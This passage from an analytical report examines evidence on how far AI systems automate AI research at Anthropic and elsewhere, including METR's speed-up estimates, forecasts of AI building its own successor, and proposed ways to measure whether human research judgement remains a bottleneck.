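METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If that is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Yet some employees said in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both could be true, since doing a little under half of the work 12 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI's independent contributions could soon matter more.

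Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

A faster pace wouldn't prove that progress had become self-sustaining. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, it can also come from a rapid increase in the amount of work done. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, so such an increase is plausible.

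In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results on real research alongside rising scores on easily checked tasks would fit Reed's argument well, but the two findings come from different companies and measures, so they may not be comparable.

Forecasts have nonetheless become bolder. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such an extrapolation is better evidence of how long a project AI could complete than of whether AI could have chosen the project.

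In May, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Vlădescu reports that Clark now considers 2027 more likely.

### What a hard last stage would look like

If human judgement is the hardest part to replace, Claude should come to lead nearly all of Anthropic's research activities, but almost none of them should become fully autonomous. Researchers would spend more and more of their time choosing and reviewing work. Progress would speed up at first, then settle at a pace limited by how fast they could do this, even if engineering kept getting cheaper.

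The index fits this pattern so far, but it would probably look the same if the last stage were easy, because AI would still take over supervised work first. The odds that Claude led a given activity rose about 35-fold between February and August. At that rate, Claude would lead 90% of activities by about February 2027. An AL5 share that stayed at zero long after that would be better evidence that the last stage is hard.

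Even then, Anthropic might be keeping people in charge for safety reasons. The index measures only the research that companies let AI do, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. If human judgement is a weak link, people's share should grow as AI labour becomes abundant. But capital includes both the chips that run AI researchers and the chips used for experiments, and a shortage of experiments would also push up capital's share. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data that would separate these two uses. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but it did not say what the share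 was.

Better evidence is hard to get because companies release it voluntarily and in fragments, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI*. CSET thinks an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Anthropic could learn more by repeating its test of next steps on each new model, using the moments when the researcher had already chosen well. If the models' result rose steadily from 20% towards 50%, AI would seem to be acquiring research taste in the same way as other abilities. If it stayed near 20% while AI kept improving at coding and running experiments, the case for a hard last stage would be much stronger.

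A larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues would test whole projects. With 30 research questions and an acceptance rate of about half, the margin of error would be roughly 18 percentage points. That is still wide, but enough to distinguish an agent whose work experts usually accept from one whose work they almost always reject.
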